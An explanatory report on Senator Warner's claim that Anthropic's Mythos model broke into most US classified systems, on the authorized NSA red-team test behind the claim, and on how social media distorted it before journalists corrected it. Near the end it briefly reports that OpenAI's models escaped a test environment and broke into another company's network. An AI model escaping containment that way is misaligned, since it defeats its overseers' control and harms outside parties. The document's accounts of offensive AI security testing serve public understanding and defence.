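# Senator Warner's claim that Anthropic's Mythos broke into classified US systems, and its correction

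## What is Mythos, and why was the NSA using it?

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told a Senate hearing that an AI model called Mythos had broken into almost all of the US government's classified computer systems within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's largest spy agency. About a week later, social media users spread the remark as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. Journalists then reported that, according to a US official, Mythos had found flaws during an authorized security test and Warner had misunderstood.

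### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Mythos is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, made by the American company Anthropic, which sells its models under the name Claude. Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model that stood out for its skill at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company never trained the model specifically for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working unaided. Within weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about.

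Anthropic held the model back because such an ability can help attackers as well as defenders. A list of a web browser's flaws, for example, helps its maintainers repair them but also helps criminals break in. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, but they warn that attackers could benefit more in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), adds that the company still had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview off general sale and let a chosen set of defenders use it first. Logan Graham, who heads the company's frontier red team, estimated in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that other companies would release comparable models within six to eighteen months,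 which would leave those defenders only a short head start.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too dangerous to sell also served as advertising, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, concludes that the abilities are more than hype, though the advance is clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

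Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos. The programme began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Members run Mythos on their own code or on widely used open-source code, then check and repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and promised to publish what it learned within 90 days. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. By then, checking, reporting and patching flaws took longer than finding them. In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into a larger access programme for security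 professionals.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems screen requests to Fable 5, the public version, and send any that touch on hacking to an older, weaker model. Similar screens cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos 5 comes without the hacking screen, and Anthropic at first offered it in that form only to Glasswing members. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June because of a US export-control directive, but says both are available again. Mythos 5 was only two days old when Warner spoke at the hearing, so any work the NSA had done with Mythos by then was probably done with Mythos Preview.

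### Finding a flaw and breaking in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker might be able to use. Exploiting a vulnerability means using it to gain access or control, and security specialists call the code that does this an "exploit". A locksmith who walks past a house and sees a weak lock on the front door has found a vulnerability but has not entered the house. To get in, the locksmith would have to open the lock, and might then face an alarm or a second locked door.

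An attack needs both steps, as Epoch AI stresses, and success at the first does not guarantee the second. Carlini and colleagues call a vulnerability "only a potential weakness" and give an example from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws there, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of these because the kernel has further layers of defence. It did succeed with local attacks, in which someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine takes full control of it.

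In a red-team exercise, an organisation authorizes people to probe its defences as an attacker would, so that it can find weak points before a real attacker does. Anthropic lists a closely related practice, penetration testing, among the uses of Mythos, and explains it as simulating a cyberattack to see how vulnerabilities might be exploited. Depending on what the organisation permits, testers may only list the vulnerabilities they find or go on to exploit them. They may also start with things an outside attacker lacks, such as a user account or the source code. A statement that a red team "got in" can therefore describe quite different events, none of which is a break-in by an outsider. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) draws the same distinction between a red-team test and an outside breach.

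A classified system is a government computer or network that holds secret information. Agencies keep such networks separate from the public internet. A hacker abroad typically breaks into a company by sending data to a machine connected to the internet, such as a mail server or an employee's laptop. This method cannot reach a network with no connection to the internet, however clever the attacking software is. The attacker needs another way in, such as a disloyal employee or an infected memory stick that someone carries inside. One careless connection can undo the separation.

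An AI model faces the same obstacle. Glasswing members ordinarily reach Mythos through cloud services. Mythos could not reach a sealed network from the internet, so somebody with access would have to make the model available inside or give it a copy of the software to study outside. Once the model was inside, the separation would no longer protect the network from it, and the software would have the same flaws there as anywhere else.

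### The agency, the general and the senator

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense and works on both attack and defence. It describes its field as cryptology, the making and breaking of codes, which in its case covers signals intelligence (collecting and reading foreign communications) and cybersecurity. It also supports operations in computer networks. The NSA says its defensive task is to prevent and eradicate threats to "national security systems", which include classified networks. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both attack and defence, because the NSA could use a flaw in a mail server to read a foreign ministry's mail and would also want to repair that flaw quickly in American servers.

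US Cyber Command, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as the military's offensive cyber organization, is separate from the NSA, but one officer leads both under what officials call the "dual-hat" arrangement. Since the spring of 2026 that officer has been General Joshua Rudd, a career special-operations commander whom the Senate confirmed by 71 votes to 29 on 10 March, according to SecurityWeek's *Senate Confirms Joshua Rudd to Lead NSA and US Cyber Command*. The previous permanent head, General Timothy Haugh, lost the job in April 2025, and an acting chief ran both organizations for almost a year, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*. When Warner cited Rudd in June, Rudd was fairly new to the post, but he was responsible for defending classified networks and for much of the government's own hacking.

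Warner is Vice Chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. Its members receive classified briefings, so his remark about Mythos carried unusual weight. The secrecy of those briefings also made the remark hard to check. If Rudd told him about the model in one, nobody else in the room could freely confirm or correct the story.

### The NSA's use of Mythos before the hearing

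On paper, the NSA had reason to avoid Anthropic. In January 2026 the Defense Department and the company were negotiating a $200 million contract. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* reports that the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The deal collapsed. In early March the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which put it in the same class as the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE and in effect barred it from defence work. Anthropic sued, and by June two courts had issued contradictory rulings. Warner had accused the department of "working to bully a leading U.S. company" in a statement on 26 February, before the administration applied the label (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Raises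 Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic*, 2026).

Mythos Preview appeared about a month after the blacklisting, and parts of the government wanted it immediately. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited people familiar with the talks who said the White House was discussing with Anthropic how to deploy the model in federal agencies. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was the first to report that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources. One of them said that use was spreading within the Defense Department. Anthropic had named only 12 of the organisations with access, and a source said the NSA was among the others. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. The military was adopting Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they endangered national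 security.

Axios said it was unclear how the NSA was using Mythos, adding only that other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems for vulnerabilities. Less than two weeks later, Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, wrote as though earlier reporting had already shown the NSA scanning its own systems, which goes further than Axios did. The guess is still plausible, because the NSA's duties include protecting government networks and Glasswing exists for this kind of work.

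Officials told Bloomberg, whose report Curry summarises, that the NSA was testing how well Mythos found flaws in Microsoft software and comparing it with the agency's other tools. The model's speed and efficiency had impressed the agency in early trials. The officials did not say which flaws Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew of them. Curry points out that the agency's own systems almost certainly include Microsoft products, so such tests could help it defend itself as well as spy.

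In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to guide the use of Mythos and adapt it to particular tasks, according to people familiar with the arrangement. The newspaper also said that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations, meaning operations against other countries' networks, but its evidence for this was thin. Tom's Hardware notes that the sources could not say whether the engineers were helping with any active operation. The sources said only that Mythos was expected to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks. Small Wars Journal's digest of the story, *Financial Times* (2026), also treats offensive use as unconfirmed.

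All of these reports about the NSA rely on anonymous sources. Axios, Bloomberg and the Financial Times agree that the agency had the model, and that seems safe to accept. The accounts of testing on Microsoft products and of engineers on site each come from a single outlet. Anthropic said publicly in April that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, and on 9 June that it would deploy Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government". Neither announcement named the NSA, and none of the press accounts described here mentioned a test on classified networks.

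## What did Senator Warner say, and how did The Economist use it?

### The hearing

Warner made the remark on the morning of Thursday 11 June 2026, at a public hearing of the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Some outlets later named the wrong committee. The official notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses: Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group; David Feith of the Hudson Institute; Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute; and Sarah Myers West of AI Now. None of them came from the NSA or Anthropic, so none could speak for either about a secret test.

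Most of the hearing was about money. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, talked about mortgages, small businesses, fraud and competition with China in his opening remarks, published in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked about Nvidia's chip sales to China and whether taxpayers would end up rescuing indebted AI companies, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Mythos was still a natural subject for a banking committee. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had met the largest US banks to discuss the model, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

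Warner mentioned the test only briefly. The most reliable wording is in the Associated Press' report of 23 June, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), in which he says of Mythos that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner said his source was the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, which means General Rudd.

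The committee webcast the hearing and PBS carried it live, but the committee's hearing page has no transcript. The committee's Democrats published only Warren's part. Press accounts do not name the witness Warner was addressing, and most quote only the one sentence.

Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* has a longer version of Warner's remarks. In it, he says "thank God it was Anthropic", recalls that the head of the NSA "came and said" what the tool had done, and argues that voluntary testing will not be enough once "a less ethical CEO" has a comparable model. The blog gives no source for the passage, and an ellipsis follows the word "hours", so an important qualification could be missing there. The passage probably reflects Warner's general argument, because Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* also reports that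 he was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. On this reading, he was praising Anthropic and using Mythos as an example of what a less careful company might one day sell.

### From the testers to the magazine

Warner got the story from Rudd, who presumably got it from the people who ran the test or their superiors. The Economist then took it from Warner. Details could have been lost each time someone passed it on.

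The loss of detail could have begun inside the government. Testers normally record which systems they examined, how far they got and how long each stage took. A general who runs two large organizations usually hears a summary, often after several layers of staff have shortened it. In a hypothetical case where a model found serious flaws in nine systems out of ten and testers used two of those flaws to get in, someone summarizing this in a hurry could say "it got into nearly everything" without intending to mislead.

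Accounts of the conversation between Rudd and Warner differ. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* says Rudd told Warner "directly", while The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Breached 'Almost All' Classified Systems in Hours* says he briefed "lawmakers" about a red-team exercise. The difference matters because other senators at a briefing could have corrected Warner if he got Rudd's words wrong, whereas only Rudd could do so after a private conversation. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood. If so, the main error occurred in their conversation, though Rudd may also have spoken loosely. Warner worked in the technology industry before politics, but he could still have missed that specialists use everyday phrases such as "broke into" and "got in" with narrower meanings.

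The hearing was also in open session, so Warner could not reveal classified details such as the names of the systems. He was making an argument, too, and a short, striking line suited that better than a careful one.

The sentence Warner spoke does not mention a test. If the longer version is accurate, the word "testing" came up moments later, but it referred to the tests Warner wanted the government to run on AI models before companies release them. In a red-team exercise, by contrast, testers use the model to test a network. Somebody could follow Warner's whole argument about testing without realizing that the break-in he described was part of a test. The sentence also presents the model as the only actor and leaves out the people who authorized and ran the exercise.

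International Business Times UK noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. When the Associated Press asked about the matter, the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

### What the sentence leaves open

"Broke into" could mean several things. Mythos might have found a flaw that would let an attacker in, or the testers might have used such a flaw against a copy of a system. They might also have taken over an ordinary user's account on a live network, or reached the secret files. Virtual Uncle says the "credible reading" is that the NSA used replicas of its networks, but it names no source, so this is best treated as a guess.

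Warner said "almost all" without giving a total. International Business Times UK paraphrases this as nearly every system that Mythos "was tested against", and The Bridge Chronicle as nearly all "targeted" systems. Both paraphrases add a limit that changes the claim substantially. The limit is plausible, since testers normally work on a chosen set of systems. But getting into eleven of twelve chosen systems would be a notable test result, while getting into almost every classified system the US government owns would mean that its secrets had almost no protection against anyone who could bring such a model inside.

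The word "our" is also unclear. It probably meant the whole US government if Warner was speaking for himself, but it could have meant the NSA or the military if he was repeating Rudd's words. "Systems" might mean entire networks, single computers or the software that runs on them. If it meant software, the claim could be far less dramatic, because many networks run the same commercial products. By the end of April the NSA was already trying Mythos on Microsoft software. If the model found one serious flaw in a product that almost all classified networks use, an official could truthfully say that almost all of them had the flaw, even if nobody had entered any of them. The wording allows this reading, but there is no evidence that this is what happened.

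Warner did not say what the "hours" covered. They might be the time for one system or for all of them, and they might include only the time the model was running, not the work of bringing it onto a sealed network and checking its findings. Straight Arrow takes the contrast with "weeks" to be a comparison with human testers, which is the natural reading, though Warner's sentence does not mention them. Of the parts of the claim, the large time saving depends least on what "broke into" meant, because merely finding flaws in hours instead of weeks would be impressive.

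### The Economist's briefing

On 12 June the administration issued the export-control directive, which barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two days later The Economist published a briefing, "Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic". The briefing argued against the way the administration had acted, and the test on classified systems was not its subject.

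Warner's line appeared in a comparison between AI and encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Encryption is an obvious precedent because the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s. In Virtual Uncle's summary, encryption was powerful but narrow, whereas an advanced AI model is powerful and useful for almost everything, so the old approach to export controls fits it badly. Virtual Uncle credits this comparison to Warner, apparently by mistake.

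Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist briefing, later explained that he had used the quotation "to give a sense of Mythos' potency", and he regretted printing it without caveats. Straight Arrow notes that The Economist quoted Warner accurately. But the briefing did not warn readers that the claim was second-hand, that "broke into" might not be literal, or that the setting was probably an authorized test. It also quoted Warner without his argument for mandatory testing, which he had made the claim to support at the hearing.

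The comparison with encryption would have worked as well with a weaker statement, for instance that Mythos had found flaws in secret government systems within hours. Read literally, the quotation fits poorly in an article that criticises the directive, since there would be strong reason to restrict a tool that could open almost every classified system in an afternoon. This suggests that the magazine used the line for colour and did not examine it as a factual claim. Readers could reasonably have taken it as fact, because a respected magazine had printed it and it came from the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, who attributed it to the head of the NSA.

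### Warner's case for mandatory testing

Warner had been pressing for compulsory rules before he mentioned the test in public. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, also with voluntary help from industry.

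The next day Warner questioned Bessent about the order at a Senate Finance Committee hearing. According to FedScoop, Warner said that having "only a voluntary regime" would put the banking system and national security at risk, and called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change from the previous draft was to shorten the clearinghouse deadline from 90 days to 30. Warner insisted that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bessent said the final order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety". FedScoop's account of the exchange contains nothing about classified systems.

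Anthropic was also asking for compulsory testing, broadly the same kind of rule Warner wanted. *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 10 June, the day before the hearing, arguing that AI models should have to pass technical tests and audits before release, as aircraft do. The Mythos story helped Warner's case because it suggested that an AI model could threaten the country's best-protected computers, and that the country had been lucky in which company built it first. He therefore had a motive to choose a dramatic example, but that is not evidence that he knowingly exaggerated.

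On 21 July he turned the position into a bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, as part of a package of AI legislation. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign. The bill would require companies to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to any "frontier" model at least 21 days before release. Companies would have to provide the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the software needed to run it. The NSA could then run the model on its own computers, including those not connected to the internet. The bill would thus give the NSA a legal right to early access to every such model, similar to the access it had to Mythos through an arrangement with Anthropic.

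The bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs very well, or that someone could modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board of officials and outside experts would work out how to measure this performance. A company that failed to give access would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it over, or face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market. The bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, test how a new model affects their systems before its release.

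The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill would not require companies to get the government's approval before releasing a model or to fix the problems that testing revealed. The NSA would only offer guidance. The bill also does not specify what happens if the agency cannot finish testing within 21 days. The firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the congressional session.

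The prepared text of Warner's Senate floor speech presenting the package did not repeat the claim about classified systems. The text, published by his office as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), makes the milder claim that advanced models can "help identify cyber vulnerabilities" and automate sophisticated attacks. Warner may have left the story out because the press had already reported the official's correction, but the speech neither mentions the June remark nor withdraws it. Two weeks later, he and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask for a testing framework set in law. As an example of the danger, their letter, in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), also from his office, instead cites a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another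 company's network.

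## How did the quote become a story that AI had hacked the NSA?

The Economist's briefing appeared on Sunday 14 June, but hardly anyone picked up Warner's line for about six days. Tom's Hardware writes that the report "initially went under the radar", and the cryptocurrency news site Yellow gives the same account in *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral*. The line spread on X over the weekend of 20 and 21 June, and Yellow reports that Mythos was trending within hours.

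The quotation was easy to miss in The Economist, where it appeared in the third paragraph of a paywalled article whose headline was about President Trump's treatment of Anthropic. A screenshot of one alarming sentence is free and takes a few seconds to read.

The ban on foreign access probably helped the story spread too. By 20 June, Anthropic's two newest models had been offline for eight days. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) notes that Anthropic said the directive did not specify the government's security concern. People who wanted an explanation could find one in Warner's remark, whether or not the test had anything to do with the ban.

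### The weekend of 20 and 21 June

Yellow attributes the spread to two unnamed accounts, an AI commentator and a prediction-market account. *NSA Director Claims Anthropic’s Mythos Cracked Nearly All Classified Systems in Hours*, a post on the security blog Black & White Path, reports that on 21 June a well-known X account that follows AI posted a large card headed "Breaking" with Warner's quote. It says other accounts then reposted the card, including that of Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events.

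Black & White Path is a weak source. Its article condenses another text, apparently a Chinese one, and gets basic facts wrong. It says Warner made his remark in a closed-door briefing, but the committee webcast the hearing. It also says the government ordered the ban after the posts went viral, but the directive came more than a week earlier. Its description of how the story spread matches Yellow's, though both could have drawn on the same source.

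The best-known version of the claim began with the words "NSA confirms". Virtual Uncle describes a screenshot with the caption "BREAKING: NSA confirms", and Straight Arrow gives the wording as "NSA confirms a breach". Neither identifies the account that wrote it first. The screenshot may be the same card that Black & White Path describes, but the descriptions are too brief to tell.

The claim also reached Hacker News, a forum where programmers and others share, vote on and discuss links. On 21 June a user called ricksunny submitted the Economist article and replaced its headline with "NSA director: 'Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems in hours"". Ten hours later the post had 37 points and 37 comments, a modest response for that site, and users had flagged it as unsuitable.

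A second Hacker News item that weekend linked to Henderson's blog post, *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours*. The rest of the post's title placed the breach in a red-team exercise. Forum visitors could therefore see the claim with or without the test mentioned in the title.

### How the sentence changed

At the hearing, Warner said that a tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", according to the Associated Press story that SecurityWeek carried. He attributed this to Rudd, the head of the NSA. The Economist kept both attributions. It wrote that Warner had said Rudd "had told him that Mythos" did this, and it put the rest of the claim in quotation marks.

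The quotation was accurate, but the sentence was easy to misread. Warner's public words appeared in quotation marks after a statement about what Rudd had told him, so a hurried reader could take them for Rudd's.

Later versions went much further. The table compares the original with The Economist's version and four others. One is a post on X by an account called The Assembly, which the blogger mithel quotes without a date in *Mythos*. Another is *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach, Prompting Export Ban* (2026), a summary in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says entries in the monitor do not represent its official views.

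| Version | Who makes the claim | Mention of a test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner at the hearing, 11 June | Warner, citing the head of the NSA | None | Original |
| The Economist, 14 June | Warner, citing Rudd | None | Names Rudd and Mythos |
| Hacker News title, 21 June | "NSA director" | None | Drops Warner, "told" and "not in weeks" |
| "NSA confirms" posts, 20–21 June | The NSA | In some posts | Adds official confirmation |
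| The Assembly's post, undated | The account itself | Implied | Drops Warner and Rudd; limits the claim to the NSA's networks |
| OECD summary, 21 June | Nobody named | "Red team exercise" | Adds Fable 5 and a cause for the ban |

Dropping Warner from the sentence did the most damage. Readers could no longer see that a politician was repeating something he had heard, and the country's top signals-intelligence officer appeared to be announcing that his own defences had failed. The Hacker News title made this change by deleting a few words. The text it kept in quotation marks matched the article, except that it omitted "not in weeks".

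As a result, two users in the comments reacted as though Rudd, the NSA director, had made an announcement about the test, although he had made no public statement about it. One accused him of lying to the public, and the other asked why the head of the NSA would not keep such a thing quiet.

The phrase "NSA confirms" went further than the Hacker News title because it implied that a breach had already been reported and that the agency had verified it. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out that the NSA had issued no official statement.

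Virtual Uncle reports that some early posts spoke of "classified test systems" and that others left out the word "test", which made the event look like a live breach. The posts that kept the word could also mislead. A "test system" is normally a copy set up for practice, whereas a test of classified systems may involve the real networks. Those posts therefore implied that Mythos had attacked a copy, but Warner had not said which machines it attacked.

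The Assembly's post mentioned the test but still exaggerated. It said the NSA had "turned Mythos loose on their own most protected networks", which correctly suggests that the agency was in charge. But it opened with the claim that the NSA had "just proved nothing is secure anymore", and it gave no source for any of this. It also changed Warner's "our classified systems" to "their classified systems". Warner may have meant the whole government's networks, so the change could have narrowed his claim, but it also made a better story because the victim was now a famous spy agency.

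The blogger mithel took the post as fact and concluded from it that governments have "real justification" for supporting an AI race. The blog also cited the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found in Firefox with Mythos. Documented successes like that one made the NSA story easier to believe.

One headline also dropped the word "almost". On 21 June the Indian news app Inshorts ran a short item by Mishra (2026), *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, which referred readers to the Russian state broadcaster RT for more. The text kept "almost all" and mentioned Warner, but anyone who read only the headline would have seen neither.

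The OECD summary stated that Mythos and Fable 5 had reportedly breached NSA systems in a red-team exercise, "leading to a US government export ban". Warner could not have linked the test to the ban, because he spoke the day before the government imposed it. He had not mentioned Fable 5 either. The summary may have included it because the ban covered both models.

A news aggregator's summary of Henderson's post made a different mistake by dating the red-team exercise to 11 June, the date of the hearing. Because the ban followed on 12 June, this made it look as though the government had acted the day after a shocking test result. Nobody had said publicly when the test took place.

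Most of these changes came from shortening a sentence or combining it with other Anthropic news from that month, and none required inventing a whole story. "NSA confirms" is harder to excuse, because the NSA had not commented.

### Doubts at the time

Many people doubted the claim at once. One Hacker News user pointed out that the article relied on one person's account of what another had said. Another noted that neither Warner nor Rudd was a security specialist, and that Warner was using the story to support a policy he wanted. This user suspected that the original finding was closer to a serious potential vulnerability in one critical system, with a warning that Mythos could probably find similar ones elsewhere. The user was guessing, but correctly distinguished finding a flaw from using it.

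The CyberSec Guru made the same point about sourcing more thoroughly on 21 June. It said the entire primary record was one second-hand quotation. There was no incident report, no technical bulletin from the NSA or from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and no independent confirmation of which systems were involved. The lack of these documents was enough to discredit "NSA confirms", but it is much weaker evidence that no test happened, because the NSA would not normally publish the results of a test on secret networks.

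Even this careful article made an error on the point that had misled others. It correctly described Warner as relaying what Rudd had told him, but a few lines later it described Rudd as "testifying about his own agency's capabilities", although Rudd did not testify at the hearing.

Other users asked how Mythos could have reached networks that are cut off from the internet. One commenter suspected that the NSA had run a copy of the model inside its protected network. Another asked whether the claim meant only that the agency had already put Mythos on those networks and given it computing power. A third guessed that the systems inside were as sloppily secured as those of any large organisation, but that the outer barrier was as strong as ever.

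These objections were strong reasons to doubt that an AI had broken in from outside. Warner's sentence could still have been true, since a model that someone had brought inside could have broken into a great many systems. But if Mythos started inside the barrier, its success would be better evidence about the networks' internal security than about the chance of a foreign hacker getting in.

Some commenters then argued that Mythos was nothing special. One claimed that other leading models could do the same, perhaps in days instead of hours. Another replied that a weaker model might take too long for the attack to be practical, or might keep trying small variations of an approach that could never work. Nobody in the discussion had data from the test, so they could not settle the matter.

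Another argument was that US allies would immediately cut their shared computer connections with the United States if it really had such a weapon. This is weak evidence, because allies might have known that the claim concerned a test, or might have chosen not to react in public.

The sharpest public rejection came from Mike Belshe, chief executive of BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients. Yellow reports that Belshe called the story false almost as soon as it spread, and that his reply drew wide attention in the cryptocurrency industry. According to International Business Times UK, he was rejecting the "NSA confirms" framing. He was right on that narrower point, which anyone could have checked by looking for an NSA statement. Neither outlet suggests that Belshe had inside knowledge of the test.

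Much of the Hacker News argument was about the submission's title. One user complained that it did not match the article's headline, then insisted that the article contained nothing about Mythos breaking into classified systems. Another user quoted the third paragraph, and the first admitted to having missed it. The submitter replied that successful posts often had a more descriptive title than the original. Under the forum's guidelines, users should keep the original title unless it is misleading or clickbait. The new title did describe something in the article, but adding Warner's name would have made it more faithful.

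### How far the correction travelled

Joshi, who had written the Economist briefing, posted his first caveats on X on 21 June, while the claim was still spreading. Straight Arrow sought comment from Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources. She praised Joshi for speaking up but said that corrections on social media "often do not go viral" and may never reach the people who believed the original claim. She also said definite, dramatic wording tends to provoke an emotional reaction, so people share it without asking where it came from.

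The "NSA confirms" posts fit her description of dramatic wording well. Joshi's reply was harder to share because readers had to accept that an accurate quotation had left a false impression. Many people also posted the false version, while the correction began with one person. Someone who saw the claim on Polymarket's account would not necessarily have seen a defence journalist's post.

Rubinson was describing a general pattern, and Straight Arrow quotes no measurements from her for this case. The outlet's summary also makes her view a little stronger by changing her "often" to "typically" when it says that corrections do not spread as widely. Neither Straight Arrow nor Virtual Uncle gives view counts for the "NSA confirms" posts, and Yellow calls the claim "viral" without figures. A fair comparison would need counts for the main posts on both sides, taken at the same time. Even those would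 not show how many people saw both or who believed them, since a view count only records how often X displayed a post.

The correction reached Hacker News the day after the thread began, when most of the comments were already about a day old. One user reported that the journalist had admitted leaving out context, and another pasted in Joshi's second post, in which a US official said that Warner had misunderstood. People who had read the thread on 21 June would have had to come back to see either message.

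The first of those two users also embellished the correction, summarizing Joshi's caveats as saying that testers who already had access to the secret network had used Mythos to work faster. Joshi had written only that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". The detail about access was plausible, but the user had added it and put it in quotation marks as if Joshi had written it.

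Tom's Hardware and International Business Times UK both reported Joshi's correction within about a day, so readers of the technology press could learn of it almost as soon as they heard the claim. A few posts and one forum thread are not enough evidence to tell whether most people who saw "NSA confirms" ever learned of the correction.

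## Who corrected the claim, and what did each correction say?

Between 21 and 23 June, Joshi posted two corrections on X and the Associated Press published another. The corrections differ in their evidence and claims, but some outlets combined them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, for instance, combined Joshi's 21 June statement with news of an authorized test, which he had not reported that day.

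### Joshi's first post

In his post of 21 June, Joshi stood by the quotation but wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. He said the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools" under very particular conditions. He also called the lack of caveats a mistake, according to Straight Arrow, which quotes the post at length.

Joshi softened his warning with "I think", and his use of "surely" suggests he was inferring. He cited no official, document or tester. The inference was reasonable, because professional testers rarely rely on a single tool and somebody had to make special arrangements before Mythos could examine a sealed network. But it was a defence journalist's judgement about what must have happened, and it added no new facts about the test.

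In his post, Joshi argued from general plausibility. If he had checked Warner's claim with somebody who knew about the test, he could have passed on what that person told him, so The Economist probably had nothing to support the quotation except Warner's public words.

Joshi did not write that the NSA had authorized the test, or that Warner had got anything wrong. *The Mythos NSA Story Is Amazing*, a blog essay whose author knew only Joshi's post, accepts all of its caveats and describes the exercise as "almost certainly" controlled and authorized. The author admits to assuming this because nothing in public contradicted it. The essay settles on a claim the author considers defensible, that Mythos, with other tools and under particular conditions, helped to compromise well-defended systems within hours. Even that went further than the official who spoke to the Associated Press on 23 June,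 because compromising a system means getting into it.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) and International Business Times UK call Joshi The Economist's defence editor, while other press accounts call him its Washington bureau chief. He may have changed posts. Either job would bring him into regular contact with US officials, and one of them was soon in touch with him.

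### Joshi's second post

Joshi's next post began "An update". A commenter had pasted it into the Hacker News thread by about 19:30 GMT on 22 June, so Joshi wrote it that day or the day before. The 22nd is more likely, because a Tom's Hardware article from that day mentioned only his statement of the 21st.

This time Joshi cited a US official, who told him that Warner "misunderstood" Rudd. The official said Rudd did use the "hours, not weeks" wording, but the work with Mythos was part of a red-teaming effort, which Joshi explained as "testing the security of internal networks". Joshi added that people had widely assumed this. The commenter's copy of the post stops there, but according to Defense One, the post also said the official had told Joshi that the NSA's red teams no longer had access to Mythos, because their authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing.

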